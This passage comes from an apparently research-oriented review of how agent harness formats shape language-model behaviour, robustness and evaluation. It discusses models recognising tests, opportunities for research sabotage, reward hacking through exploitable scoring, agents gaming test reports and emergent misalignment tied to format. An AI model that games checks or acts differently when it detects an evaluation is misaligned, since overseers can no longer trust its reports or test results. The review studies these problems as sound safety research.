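The standard probe had learned to detect the benchmark layout. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect on it. A probe trained on all four groups did much better, which Devbunova takes as a sign that the model also represents the purpose of a prompt. That conclusion is less secure, because the conversational "test questions" were opening lines from a collection of dialogues and don't obviously look like tests. The second probe may have learned to recognise the source of each group instead.

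The experiment shows that layout alone can produce a high probe score. It does not show that the model believes it is being tested or acts differently as a result. It also used one small model and single prompts.

For agents, the closest evidence on the harness itself is the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. Its researchers wanted tests that look more like real use, so they compared Petri, an automated auditing tool, with their own modified harness on tasks that give a model the chance to sabotage research. Models showed less unprompted awareness of being evaluated under the modified harness. When asked to judge transcripts, models were also less likely to classify those from the modified harness as tests.

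Changing a harness can therefore make a test less recognisable. But the comparison was between whole harnesses, so it doesn't show which feature of Petri, such as the tool list or the system prompt, gave the test away. The measurement is also imperfect, because the model running the test can abandon a line of conversation and try another, and the published figures for unprompted awareness come from the last one it tried. The case study acknowledges that this model may sometimes have settled on a conversation where it merely failed to notice the tested model's awareness.

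### Other explanations for unsafe agents

Agents could behave worse than chat models even if the format had no effect on their values.

Developers may simply provide too little safety training for agent work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that training in tool use usually aims at capability, and Anthropic's safety training used chat-like prompts. If this is the whole explanation, safety training under one agent harness should improve conduct about equally under others. If conduct depends on the harness, the improvement should be largest under the one used in training. An experiment could test this by giving a safety-trained agent the same harmful requests under its training harness and under a different one.

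Long tasks could also distract a model from its rules. An agent may read thousands of lines of code between an instruction not to push changes and a point where pushing them would be convenient. If distraction is the cause, misconduct should increase with episode length in any format. To test this, researchers could place the same decision early or late in a task, or add the same amount of text to a chat.

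Finally, the situations may permit different actions. A chat model without an email tool can't send a threatening email, so its perfect record partly reflects a lack of opportunity. An action such as deleting files can also be acceptable in a disposable sandbox but harmful on a user's computer. A fair comparison has to keep the tools and consequences the same and change only how the harness presents them.

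Each of these explanations could account for much of the gap in Anthropic's study, but they don't account well for the experiments with Python strings, where the model had no tools and answered a single short question. Missing safety data for that format is also an unlikely cause, because the original GPT-4o behaved well in it. At least in these artificial cases, training had tied bad conduct to the format.

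### Whether a constant format has produced a proxy goal

None of these experiments shows an agent acquiring a proxy goal because part of the format stayed the same in every environment. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at a goal, so it is quite different from running to the end of a CoinRun level. Reward hacking in Anthropic's study is closer to a proxy goal, but it arose from exploitable flaws in the scoring. The account of that study doesn't compare training under one harness with training under several.

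Such a comparison could train two agents to fix the same bugs. For the first agent, every episode would end with a passing test report in the same place, so fixing the bug and producing that report would always coincide. For the second, the report would be moved or absent in some episodes. Both agents would then face tasks where they could produce the report without fixing the bug. If only the first agent competently pursued the report, the report's constant presence and position in training would have shaped its goal. If both fixed the bug but the first did so less reliably, it would have lost skill.

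## Measuring the structural variety of a set of environments

Testing whether varied formats make an agent more adaptable requires training sets that differ in structural variety and little else, so researchers need a way to measure that variety. Most existing measures describe content. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts the tools its training tasks cover (373), and other developers compare text embeddings to filter out tasks with similar meanings. A set could score well on both measures and still use the same syntax for every tool call.

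Structural variety can be measured by listing the structural factors, recording each environment's value on each factor, flagging the factors that are the same in every environment, and scoring the rest.

### Listing the factors

The following list covers the factors that recur in the experiments on agents.

| Factor | What to record | Example values |
|---|---|---|
| Call syntax | How the model writes an action | Bash block, JSON object, XML-style tags |
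| Tool names | Names of tools and their parameters | `Go`, `NavigateTo` |
| Observation wrapper | Labels, order and truncation of results | Plain text, labelled fields, output cut at 10,000 characters |
| History policy | Which earlier turns stay in the prompt | All, the last five, a summary |
| Turn limit | The maximum, and whether the agent can see it | 30 and hidden, 100 and shown |
| Stopping command | What ends an episode | A printed phrase, a `finish` tool |
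| System prompt | Standing rules and required procedures | Output format only, a full workflow |
| File paths | Where the files are and how paths are written | `/workspace`, `/testbed`, relative paths |

The values should come from the text the model receives, not from the harness's name, and should describe the template rather than the finished prompt. If 1,000 system prompts differ only in the name of the repository, a program that compares whole prompts will count 1,000 values instead of one.

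Averaging over the factors can hide one that never changes. If seven of the eight factors each take four equally common values and the eighth is constant, the average is 3.6 values per factor, which suggests good variety. But a model can come to depend on the eighth factor because it never changes, so constant factors should be listed separately.

The shares should be counted over the examples that change the model, not over environments. In GRPO, a group of attempts contributes nothing if all of them fail. If a weak model never succeeds when tool calls are in XML, XML adds no variety to its training, even if half the environments use it.

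### Entropy and the effective number of values

Suppose a factor takes several values, and value *i* appears in a share *p*ᵢ of the training examples. The Shannon entropy of the factor, measured in bits, is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

The entropy *H* is 0 for a constant factor and reaches its maximum when all values are equally common. The *effective number of values*, 2 to the power *H*, is the number of equally common values that would give the same entropy. It is easier to interpret than an entropy in bits.

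The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, describes a family of open models trained with tool descriptions in three formats. XML and Markdown each made up 40% of the descriptions, which leaves 20% for JSON. The entropy is

*H* = −(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.52 bits,

and 2 to the power 1.52 is about 2.87. The training data was therefore almost as varied in this respect as an even split among three formats. The tool calls also came in three formats, but the team gives a share only for XML (50%). Depending on how JSON and a typed form of XML divided the rest, the effective number of call formats was between 2 and 2.83.

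An uneven split between harnesses scores much lower than an even one. Peng and colleagues recorded 89% of their bug-fixing trajectories under mini-swe-agent and the rest under OpenHands, which gives an effective number of about 1.4 harnesses.

However, a low score doesn't prove that the rarer value had no effect. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the levels made agents pursue it far more reliably. Yet if we class each level as either "coin at the end" or "coin placed randomly", the effective number is only 1.10. Entropy measures how evenly the values are spread, but a model may need only enough examples of the rarer value to learn from.

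Entropy also doesn't measure how different the values are. In the linear example, alternating the format feature between 3 and 2.9 worked far more slowly than alternating it between 3 and −3, yet both have an entropy of 1 bit.

The entropy of a numerical factor depends on how its values are grouped. A turn limit drawn at random from 20 to 100 has an entropy of about 6.3 bits if every limit counts as a separate value, and about 2 bits if the limits are grouped into four equal ranges. A developer can use entropy to compare the same factor in two training sets if the values are grouped the same way in both, but comparing the entropy of turn limits with that of call syntax is not very useful.

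### Variety within each domain

A factor can be perfectly balanced across a set of environments and still never vary within a domain. Suppose a training set has eight environments, four for coding and four for web browsing, and each contributes equally.

| Training set | Coding | Web | Entropy overall | Entropy within a domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | 4 JSON | 4 XML | 1 bit | 0 bits |
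| Partly crossed | 3 JSON, 1 XML | 1 JSON, 3 XML | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| Fully crossed | 2 JSON, 2 XML | 2 JSON, 2 XML | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The last column measures *crossed variety*, the variation in format within domains. It is the conditional entropy *H*(*F* | *D*), where *F* is the format and *D* the domain. This is the average of the format's entropy in each domain, weighted by the domain's share of the examples.

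The difference *H*(*F*) − *H*(*F* | *D*) measures how much the format reveals about the domain. In the separated set it is 1 bit, so the call syntax identifies the domain. An agent trained on that set has seen two syntaxes but has never repaired code with XML calls. It could learn two narrow skills, each tied to its own syntax. It could also learn to use the syntax as a cue for which kind of work to do, which would be impossible if every environment used JSON.

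The experiments on conduct suggest that models pick up such cues. When the poisoned recipes in a data set were all for fish, GPT-4o later misbehaved on fishing trips but not on road trips. The same calculation therefore applies to any grouping that should not become linked to a format. For example, *D* can stand for whether an agent can exploit an environment's scoring. A result of 0 bits within those groups would mean that exploitable scoring always comes with one format and sound scoring with another.

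Conditional entropy depends on how finely the domains are divided. If every domain contains a single environment with one format, it is 0 even if the formats differ between domains. The strictest version treats each task as its own domain, so conditional entropy is above 0 only if at least one task appears in more than one format.

### Covering pairs of values

The number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. Four factors with three values each make 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and a developer may not want to maintain 81 harnesses. *Pairwise coverage* takes fewer harnesses because it only requires every value of each factor to appear at least once with every value of each other factor.

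Nine well-chosen combinations are enough:

| Combination | Call syntax | Observation wrapper | History policy | Turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | JSON | Plain text | Full | 30 |
| 2 | JSON | Tags | Last five turns | 100 |
| 3 | JSON | Labelled fields | Summary | 300 |
| 4 | XML | Plain text | Last five turns | 300 |
| 5 | XML | Tags | Summary | 30 |
| 6 | XML | Labelled fields | Full | 100 |
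| 7 | Python | Plain text | Summary | 100 |
| 8 | Python | Tags | Full | 300 |
| 9 | Python | Labelled fields | Last five turns | 30 |

Four factors form six pairs, and each pair of factors has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, so there are 54 pairs of values to cover. Each combination covers six of them. Nine combinations can therefore cover at most 54, and this set covers all 54 by including each pair of values exactly once.

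If a developer instead uses three ready-made harnesses that differ on all four factors, the entropies are the same, because each factor still has three equally common values. But the three harnesses contain only 18 of the 54 pairs. A model trained on them could recognize a harness from its call syntax and assume the rest, such as how much history it will see. That assumption would always hold in training but could fail under a new harness that combines familiar features in a new way.

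Pairwise coverage doesn't guarantee coverage of larger groups of features. The nine combinations contain only 36 of the 108 possible triples, so a model could still depend on three features that always occurred together. If task domain is one of the factors, pairwise coverage guarantees that every format appears in every domain, though not necessarily equally often.

### What the counts leave out

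All of these scores depend on which factors are listed, and some constants are hard to think of. In the experiments on altered lookup tools, every tool call in the demonstrations had succeeded, and every training task had an answer. Neither fact would appear in the table of factors, yet the trained agents ignored error messages in the first case and invented answers in the second. Technical restrictions can also create constants. Zhu and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface accepts only tool names of up to 64 letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, so trajectories recorded through it can't contain a tool name with a dot, even if the developer never chose to exclude dots.

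Other differences count towards the score but hardly affect a model. Renaming a parameter key from `args` to `arguments`, for example, made almost no difference to the lookup agents. A developer could raise a training set's entropy by adding ten such variations without making the agent any more adaptable.

Counting harnesses by name has a related weakness, because several may share one design. DeepSeek-AI named six configurations in describing how it trained DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but three of them are modes of the company's own harness. If training used all six equally, the effective number is 6 when each configuration counts separately and about 3.5 when the three modes count as one. Typed XML in the K2 Team's data may also be either a third call format or a variant of the second. Entropy can't determine how different two designs must be to count as separate, so someone has to decide.

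No study found so far shows that a structural score predicts the cross-harness gap. Liu, Guan and colleagues came closest, relating two properties of training domains to performance in other domains. Those properties describe the amount of text and the length of attempts, not the variety of formats. The researchers also call for more formal measures with a firmer causal basis. The Qwen Team found that the score on one benchmark rose with the number of tool-call templates in training, but didn't measure a gap between harnesses.

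A direct test would train perhaps a dozen copies of one model on the same tasks and the same amount of data, but with different degrees of structural variety, then measure each copy's corrected gap under harnesses that none had used. If crossed variety matters as much as the arithmetic suggests, it should predict the gap better than the total number of formats does. Until someone runs such an experiment, a high score shows only that a training set gives a model fewer constants to rely on, and researchers still have to test the model to find out whether it relies on the ones that remain.

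### Rendering the same task in another format

The most direct test is to give a model the same task in two or more formats and compare the results. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) made this test systematic with FormatSpread, a method developed for classification questions. FormatSpread uses a grammar that builds each prompt from labelled fields, such as "Passage:" followed by a text. The grammar can change the separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering, but it keeps the labels' wording, so all the prompts mean the same thing.

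The *spread* is the model's accuracy under the best format minus its accuracy under the worst. With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 points across the models tested, and LLaMA-2-13B had spreads of up to 76 points. On one task, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. These were early models answering short questions, so we can infer little from these figures about the size of the spread in current agents, but we can measure it the same way.

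The spread can only grow as researchers add formats. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would raise it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Two models' spreads are therefore comparable only if both models were tested on the same number of formats, and preferably the same ones.

Another of their results suggests that counting differences is a poor way to predict a gap. They built chains of three formats, each one small change away from the last. Accuracy rose or fell steadily along about a third of the chains, which is what random ordering would produce. At least for small changes to a prompt, a format two steps away was no more predictable than a format one step away.

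The same kind of test now exists for tool calls. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL (Patil, Mao et al., 2025), tests whether models call functions correctly. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* page, the fourth version treats format sensitivity as one of the building blocks of agent work, alongside web search and memory. Researchers can also re-render the benchmark's other tasks, as *Notation Matters* (2026) did by writing the tool descriptions in a new notation, explaining it in the system prompt, and parsing the model's calls in it.

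The benchmark covers short exchanges better than long ones. *Notation Matters* could change only the input notation in the multi-turn tasks, because the scoring program requires Python-style calls. Call syntax therefore stays constant in the tasks that most resemble an agent's work. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) reports that the functions in its BFCL tests return only the arguments they receive. Those tests measure how accurately a model writes a call, but not whether it can use a real result in its next step.

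A re-rendered task must contain the same information as the original, and it is easy to omit some by mistake. In an early version of the K2 Team's compact tool descriptions, the passenger argument of an airline tool referred to a shared definition that the model was not given. The model sometimes wrote `date_of_birth` where the tool required `dob`. When the team fixed this bug, accuracy on BFCL's single-turn tasks rose from 74.65% to 76.98% across six combinations of formats. Without the fix, a researcher might have attributed the 2.3-point difference to the model's sensitivity to format.

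The scoring program can distort the result too. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) describes a BFCL setup that requires the function's name under the key "name" and marks a call wrong if the model writes "function" instead, even when the arguments are right. The paper converts such variants to one form and scores the calls again. Reporting the scores before and after conversion is useful for agents because their difference shows how much of a drop comes from malformed actions and how much from worse choices.

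Equal total scores can also hide differences between formats. Suppose a model solves 100 of 200 tasks with JSON calls and 100 with XML calls, including 20 in each format that it fails in the other. The format has apparently changed 40 outcomes. Some of those changes would happen anyway, because a model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Running every task twice in the same format gives a baseline. If 30 outcomes change between two JSON runs, the new format accounts for only about 10 of the 40.

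### Splitting the variation in scores

With several formats and repeated runs, researchers can separate these effects more systematically. For a single model, let *y* be the score on task *t* in format *f* on run *r*. Then

*y* = *μ* + *a*ₜ + *b*_f + *c*_tf + *e*_tfr,

where *μ* is the overall average, *a*ₜ is how much easier or harder the task is than average, and *b*_f is how much the format helps or hurts on all tasks. The interaction *c*_tf is what remains of the average score for that task in that format, and *e*_tfr is the variation between runs. Squaring each term and adding up the results shows how much of the total variation belongs to tasks, formats, interaction and chance.

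The interaction can be large even when the format has no overall effect. Suppose a model trained on the separated set from the earlier example gets these scores:

| Format | Coding | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| XML | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The formats have the same average, so *b*_f is zero. Coding is 10 points above the overall average and web browsing is 10 points below it. The remaining interaction is +10 points in cells where the format matches training and −10 points where it doesn't. Tasks and interaction each account for half of the variation. A leaderboard that reported only the averages would show no dependence on format.

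In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) applied this kind of analysis to whole harnesses, with models in place of tasks. They ran five open-weight models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The choice of model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12%, and differences between runs for 18%.

The shares varied greatly with the kind of work. For finding facts in long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%. For clinical data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, chance alone accounted for 40%. The shares also depend on which models are tested, since the harness looks unimportant when the models are very unequal. Researchers comparing a model trained on one format with a model trained on many should therefore use the size of the format and interaction terms,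 not their percentages.

Wang and colleagues also found that, in calculation and retrieval tasks, the share of episodes that produced any answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that the model answered under every harness, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points, so much of the apparent difference in skill came from whether the agent answered at all.

The effect of a harness often seems to vary from task to task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine agent benchmarks and estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the harness than with the model. A harness can change which tasks an agent solves without raising the total number it solves.

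Such estimates need many harnesses, but most data sets have few, and each of the nine benchmarks covers only two or three. Hardy and colleagues calculate how reliably a benchmark ranks models independently of the harness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and find that adding any number of similar tasks would raise the figure by at most about 0.10. The remaining uncertainty comes from models that do better under some harnesses than others, and only adding harnesses reduces it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used four harnesses and four safety benchmarks and estimated a similar figure at 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, which is compatible with almost any conclusion. A developer with a fixed budget for testing format dependence will often learn more from a fifth format than from another hundred tasks.

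### Reading the harness from the activations

Researchers can also run the model on tasks under several harnesses, record its activations, and train a probe to identify the harness from them. They must run every task under every harness, since otherwise the probe may learn to recognize the task, such as web browsing, instead of the harness's format, such as XML.

Probes of this kind succeed very easily. Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of ten formats a prompt used, based on LLaMA-2-7B's activations just before its answer. The classifier was at least 98% accurate on all 31 tasks. But the effect of format on the model's accuracy varied widely between tasks, so being able to identify the format from the activations did not imply that the model was sensitive to it. They did find a moderate correlation (0.42 with one worked example in the prompt and 0.56 with five) between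 the spread in the model's accuracy across formats and the accuracy of a classifier that used only the first two principal components of the activations. How prominently a model represents the format may therefore be somewhat informative about its sensitivity to format.

The linear example shows that a model may not use a feature that a probe can read. When varied training has left the format feature's weight at zero, the format has no effect on the output, but a probe can still identify it perfectly from the input. A language model is likely to represent the format in any case, because it has to write its calls in the right syntax. Even an agent that adapts perfectly to every harness would need to distinguish between them.

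*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a feature must be readable to affect behaviour, but that being readable does not show that it has an effect. A linear probe can miss a feature that the model stores in a more complicated way, so a failed probe does not rule out an effect on behaviour.

Showing that a model uses the feature requires an intervention. A researcher can run an agent on the same task in two formats, copy the activations that distinguish the formats in one run into the other, and check whether the agent chooses a different action. A change in syntax alone would be harmless, but a change in which file the agent edits, or in whether it asks before pushing code, would show that the format affects its decisions. A probe that identifies the harness 98% of the time is no cause for concern if neither this intervention nor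 re-rendering the task changes the agent's choice.

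## Varying the harness during training

Engineers who train robots in simulation often randomize the simulator's friction, lighting and object weights, so that the real world resembles one more variation. This method is called *domain randomization*. For language-model agents, it means keeping the tasks and drawing the harness from a distribution *P*:

maximize 𝔼ₓ 𝔼ₕ∼ₚ [*R*(π, *x*, *h*)],

where *R* is the score that model π earns on task *x* under harness *h*. Ordinary training is the special case in which *P* contains a single harness.

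An agent must use a call syntax that its harness can parse, so it can't learn to ignore differences in syntax the way a robot can learn to ignore differences in lighting. Varying the syntax in training therefore has to teach the agent to find the right one in the prompt, which works only if the prompt specifies it. If two harnesses send the same prompt but accept different syntaxes, the agent can only guess which one to use.

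MiniMax adopted this approach for its M2 model after a simpler one failed. According to MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* (2025), the developers started with a Python interpreter, a search engine and a browser, then added more tools, expecting the model to learn to handle unfamiliar ones. Benchmark scores rose, but performance fell sharply when they moved the model to another harness. They then varied the tools, the system prompt, the user's request, the environment's files and interfaces, and the tools' responses. M2 later did better than they expected in obscure harnesses. The account gives no scores or controlled comparison, and the developers also changed how the model reasons between actions, so it is more useful as a report of the original failure than as evidence for the remedy.

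Developers can introduce variation by rewriting recorded trajectories, by choosing a template for each episode, or by running several complete harnesses during reinforcement learning.

### Rewriting recorded trajectories

Rewriting recorded trajectories takes the least work. A program takes a recorded bug repair and changes `str_replace_editor` to `patch_file` in the tool definitions and in every call, without changing the agent's decisions. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* randomized tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompt templates in this way to train a coding model from July 2026. According to the report, the same task can appear under several equivalent configurations because its tests check the code, not the format of the trajectory. The developers also removed dependencies and added temporary command failures, truncated outputs and noisy logs so that the model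 would learn to continue after something went wrong.

Rewriting works less well when a new format should change the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent edits a file at turn 40 because of something it read at turn 5. If the rewritten version hides turn 5, the model learns to make the edit without seeing the reason for it. The alternative is to record the task again under the new harness. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes doing this for office work, using teacher models under deliberately altered harnesses. For finance and spreadsheet tasks, MiniMax sampled every task under several harnesses, which is the strictest form of crossed variety. The paper reports no comparison with a model trained on data from only one harness.

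A controlled comparison does exist for Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, or PAFT, which *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* proposes as a remedy for its supervised lookup agent. PAFT replaces a share α of the clean demonstrations *D* with altered copies *G*(*D*):

*D*_PAFT = (1 − α)*D* ∪ α*G*(*D*).

The default α is 0.3, and *G* makes three kinds of change:

- *Altered feedback* inserts an unexpected response, such as a notice that a tool is obsolete, followed by an action that corrects course.
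- *Unsolvable tasks* insert a fatal error when no other tool can do the job, and end with a refusal.
- *Altered names* rewrite tool names and documentation with synonyms and meaningless additions.

The researchers tested the agents on four of the hardest changes from their earlier experiments. The first three result columns show the change in accuracy, in points, from a baseline with unaltered tools. Training lasted 800 steps for all trained models.

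| Training | Familiar tool forbidden | Tool declared obsolete | Tool order reversed | Refusals after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2% |
| Clean demonstrations | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Altered feedback only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Unsolvable tasks only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Altered names only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
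| All three (PAFT) | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

PAFT removed most of the losses, and training on each kind of change helped mainly with the corresponding problem. The most informative result about formats came from training on altered names. This cut the loss caused by forbidding a tool from 50.4 points to 14.9, even though synonyms and meaningless additions don't forbid any tools. The agent had apparently learned to read tool descriptions, which also helped with changes it hadn't practised on.

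The results for obsolete tools and fatal errors are less surprising, because the alterations made in training closely resemble the tests. These results show that an agent can learn such responses from demonstrations, but not that it would handle other kinds of failure.

A modest share of altered data gave most of the benefit. With α at 0.2, the losses were 6.9, 7.7 and 15.8 points, and the agent refused 90.4% of the impossible tasks. An α of 0.4 gave slightly worse results than 0.3 on all four tests.

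After only 200 steps, the PAFT agent scored 28.6 points above the baseline when a familiar tool was forbidden. Losing a tool shouldn't make an agent better, so the baseline may be the ordinary agent's score at the same early stage. The comparison omits the PAFT agent's score with unaltered tools, so it can't show whether the added robustness reduced ordinary performance. The harness itself also stayed the same throughout.

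### Choosing a template for each episode

A developer can also keep the same harness software and choose a template at the start of each episode. The three description formats and three call formats in *K2-Horizon* make nine combinations. A tool described in Markdown might take calls in JSON in one episode and in XML in another. If the combinations are mixed thoroughly, the model can't infer the call format from the description format and has to read the instructions.

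The K2 Team's comparison across six of these combinations measured the effect of repairing a faulty tool description, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training on more formats. The Qwen Team's experiment with tool-call templates isolates that effect.

A model might memorize nine combinations, however. Aissi and colleagues' small model, for example, did worse on a fifth prompt formulation than on the four it had trained on. A harness that generates new tool names or tags for every episode leaves no fixed list to memorize. The prompt still has to include the names, so the model practices reading them there.

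The call template is only one part of a harness, so changing it doesn't prepare an agent to work with a shortened history or without reminders to plan. After reinforcement learning, the K2 Team found that its largest model still had gaps in unfamiliar harness formats and used a final round of supervised fine-tuning to address them.

### Running complete harnesses

A developer can also vary these features by running several complete harnesses during reinforcement learning. The KAT-Coder developers describe three kinds of overfitting and vary one part of the interaction format for each.

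| Kind of overfitting | What the model relies on | What training varies |
|---|---|---|
| Format | One way of writing tool calls | Structured function calls, commands in code blocks, calls in tags |
| Context structure | One arrangement of the history | Full history, a sliding window, summaries, different ways of cutting observations |
| Control flow | The harness's prompts to reflect and its stopping conditions | Loops ranging from minimal ReAct to explicit planning and self-reflection |

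According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, the number of harnesses matters less than whether they differ in useful ways. The developers used mini-swe-agent as a "white-box" harness, along with "black-box" harnesses including Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenHands. Mini-swe-agent never compresses the history, so its trajectories cleanly record how the model solved a task. The black-box harnesses often shorten or reorganize the history, and they are closer to the products people use.

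The training system connects to an opaque harness through a *gateway server*, which works as follows:

1. The harness sends a request to the gateway, much as it would to any model provider.
2. The gateway passes the request to the model in training and returns the reply.
3. The harness runs the tool call, updates the history in its own way and sends the next request.
4. When the episode ends, the gateway stores the trajectory in a buffer, from which the trainer draws its batches.

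The trainer doesn't need access to the harness's internal logic, so a developer can add a new harness without rewriting the training code. *Forge* (2026) describes a system built the same way, which MiniMax used to train M2.5.

Opaque harnesses make it harder to assign reward. If a harness compresses the history twice during an episode, the trainer receives three samples that begin differently but share one outcome. Another attempt at the same task might produce only one sample. This makes it hard to define GRPO's comparison between attempts consistently, which is one reason the KAT-Coder developers chose PPO. PPO can use a second network to estimate the value of each situation separately. MiniMax instead treats each request and reply as a training example but assigns credit over the whole episode. This method applies whether the harness added to the history, cut it or rewrote it.

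MiniMax found that shortening the model's history only in use, and not during training, lowered performance because the changes to its context were unfamiliar. MiniMax therefore also shortened the history during reinforcement learning. It gives no figures for the effect.

Neither developer reports an experiment that isolates the effect of harness variety. KAT-Coder-V2.5's reward rose steadily during training, but its developers did not train a copy under a single harness for comparison. They also ran most of their tests in Claude Code, one of the training harnesses. The model's score of 65.2% on SWE-bench Pro, second to Claude Opus 4.8 among the five models compared, is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in an unfamiliar harness.

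MiniMax integrated hundreds of types of harness and thousands of tool-call formats into Forge, and reports consistent improvements even with black-box harnesses. It presented M2.5's SWE-bench Verified score in OpenCode as out-of-distribution, but it also describes training "our OpenCode Agent" as a black box in Forge. Although the two versions of OpenCode may have differed, the possible overlap makes that score doubtful evidence of transfer to a new harness. M2.5's score in Droid doesn't have this problem.

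### Retokenization drift

Running complete harnesses can also subtly corrupt the training data. A language model writes *tokens*, which are numbered pieces of text, but a harness typically stores and returns ordinary text. When the harness sends the conversation back for the next turn, the model's server has to split that text into tokens again. For example, the server may read `pytest` as a single token when the model wrote it as `py` followed by `test`. This mismatch is called *retokenization drift*.

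The text is the same, but reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of particular tokens. PPO relies on the ratio

*r*ₜ = π_θ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / π′(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ),

where *a*ₜ is a token, *s*ₜ is everything before it, π′ is the version of the model that acted, and π_θ is the version that training is updating. If *a*ₜ is a token the model never wrote, the update rewards or penalizes a choice it never made.

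The KAT-Coder developers observed drift in about 40% of samples from tasks with roughly 200 turns. If drift is equally likely on every turn and independent between turns, a chance of about 0.26% per turn is enough to produce that figure, since 1 − (1 − 0.0026)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.4. At that rate, drift would affect only about 5% of 20-turn episodes, so a developer who tests a new harness on short tasks could easily overlook the problem.

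To solve this, the gateway bypasses the server's chat interface, which reapplies the chat template and splits the text into tokens again. It sends each request to a lower-level interface, so that every token used in training is one the model wrote. Without this, harnesses that run longer episodes would tend to produce noisier training data. A developer might then conclude that the model had trouble with a harness's format when the training system caused the problem.

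### Why more harnesses may not help

Training on many harnesses can still leave the most important feature constant. The coding harnesses used for KAT-Coder-V2.5 differ in their tools and histories, but in all of them the main reward for a repair depends on the same kind of tests. To separate the goal of fixing the bug from the goal of passing the tests, training would have to vary how episodes are scored.

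M2 seems to have retained a dependence of this sort despite its varied training. MiniMax tells users to keep the full history of a session, including the model's reasoning from earlier turns, and attributes many complaints about performance to harnesses that discard that reasoning. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that keeping the reasoning improved results, especially on long tasks. Discarding it also removes useful information, so the dependence isn't purely on format. Still, a harness that discards the reasoning can make M2 perform worse even if its other differences from the training harnesses are harmless.

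Each harness may also be tied to one domain, so that the model rarely sees the same kind of task in different harnesses. KAT-Coder-V2.5 combines five specialist models, including ones for software engineering, general tool use and terminal work. Each specialist supervises the final model on tasks from its own domain. If each had its own set of harnesses, the final model could learn to infer the domain from the harness. Rewriting trajectories so that the same task appears under several configurations works against this, as does recording a task under several harnesses, which MiniMax does.

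### The case for a single harness

A developer that ships its own harness can reasonably train on it. If nearly all users run the model in that harness, poor performance in others affects few people, and training can teach the model to make full use of the harness's tools.

The main weakness of this argument is that harnesses change. Users add tools and instructions, developers release new versions, and other companies put the same model into their own products. Models have begun to modify harnesses too. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, M2.7 spent 100 rounds revising an internal programming harness without human help, which improved results on the company's own evaluations by 30%. A model that depends on the old harness could benefit less from such improvements.

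Training on varied harnesses also takes more compute, especially when the model can't yet use some of them. A GRPO group contributes to training only if it contains both successes and failures. For eight independent attempts with a success rate of *p*, the chance of this is 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸, which is 99% when *p* is 50%, but 34% when *p* is 5% and 8% when *p* is 1%. Splitting training equally between an easy harness and a very hard one could therefore waste almost half of the compute. Starting with the easier harness and adding the other later would reduce the waste.

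The evidence is mixed on whether variety in training lowers a model's score in the main harness. Aissi and colleagues' small models had lower peak scores when trained on several prompt formulations, while the Qwen Team's benchmark score rose with more templates. Both experiments varied only prompts or call templates, so the effect of varying a whole harness could be quite different.

Varied training may be worthwhile even if it slightly lowers the score in the main harness. Suppose it lowers that score by 2 points and raises scores in other harnesses by 20 points. If a share *s* of the work takes place in other harnesses, varied training improves the average score when 20*s* > 2(1 − *s*), or when *s* is above about 9%. A developer could estimate the two effects by training one copy of a model in the main harness and another on the same number of episodes spread over several harnesses.

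Another option is to use one general-purpose harness for every environment. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested an agent built on Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, in visual puzzle games (ARC-AGI-3), grid labyrinths (AGI Maze) and terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1). The agent's code, prompts and tools stayed the same. Each environment supplied a task description, accepted actions in JSON and returned observations as files.

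Rodionov then changed one instruction, telling the agent to stop and report when it was unsure how to proceed. A simple script replied by reminding the agent of its goal, without giving advice about the task. The average score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.37 to 7.29 points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort. The AGI Maze score rose in seven of eight comparisons, and Terminal-Bench scores changed slightly in both directions. A single harness can thus serve very different environments, and an improvement to it can help in more than one. The higher scores also came with greater token use, so part of the gain may reflect extra computation.

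These experiments involved no training, so they don't show that a model trained only in such a harness wouldn't come to depend on it. The interaction format also varied, because each environment defined its own actions and observation files. A developer who adopts one general harness could vary these definitions during training and get some of the benefits of variety without maintaining many harnesses.

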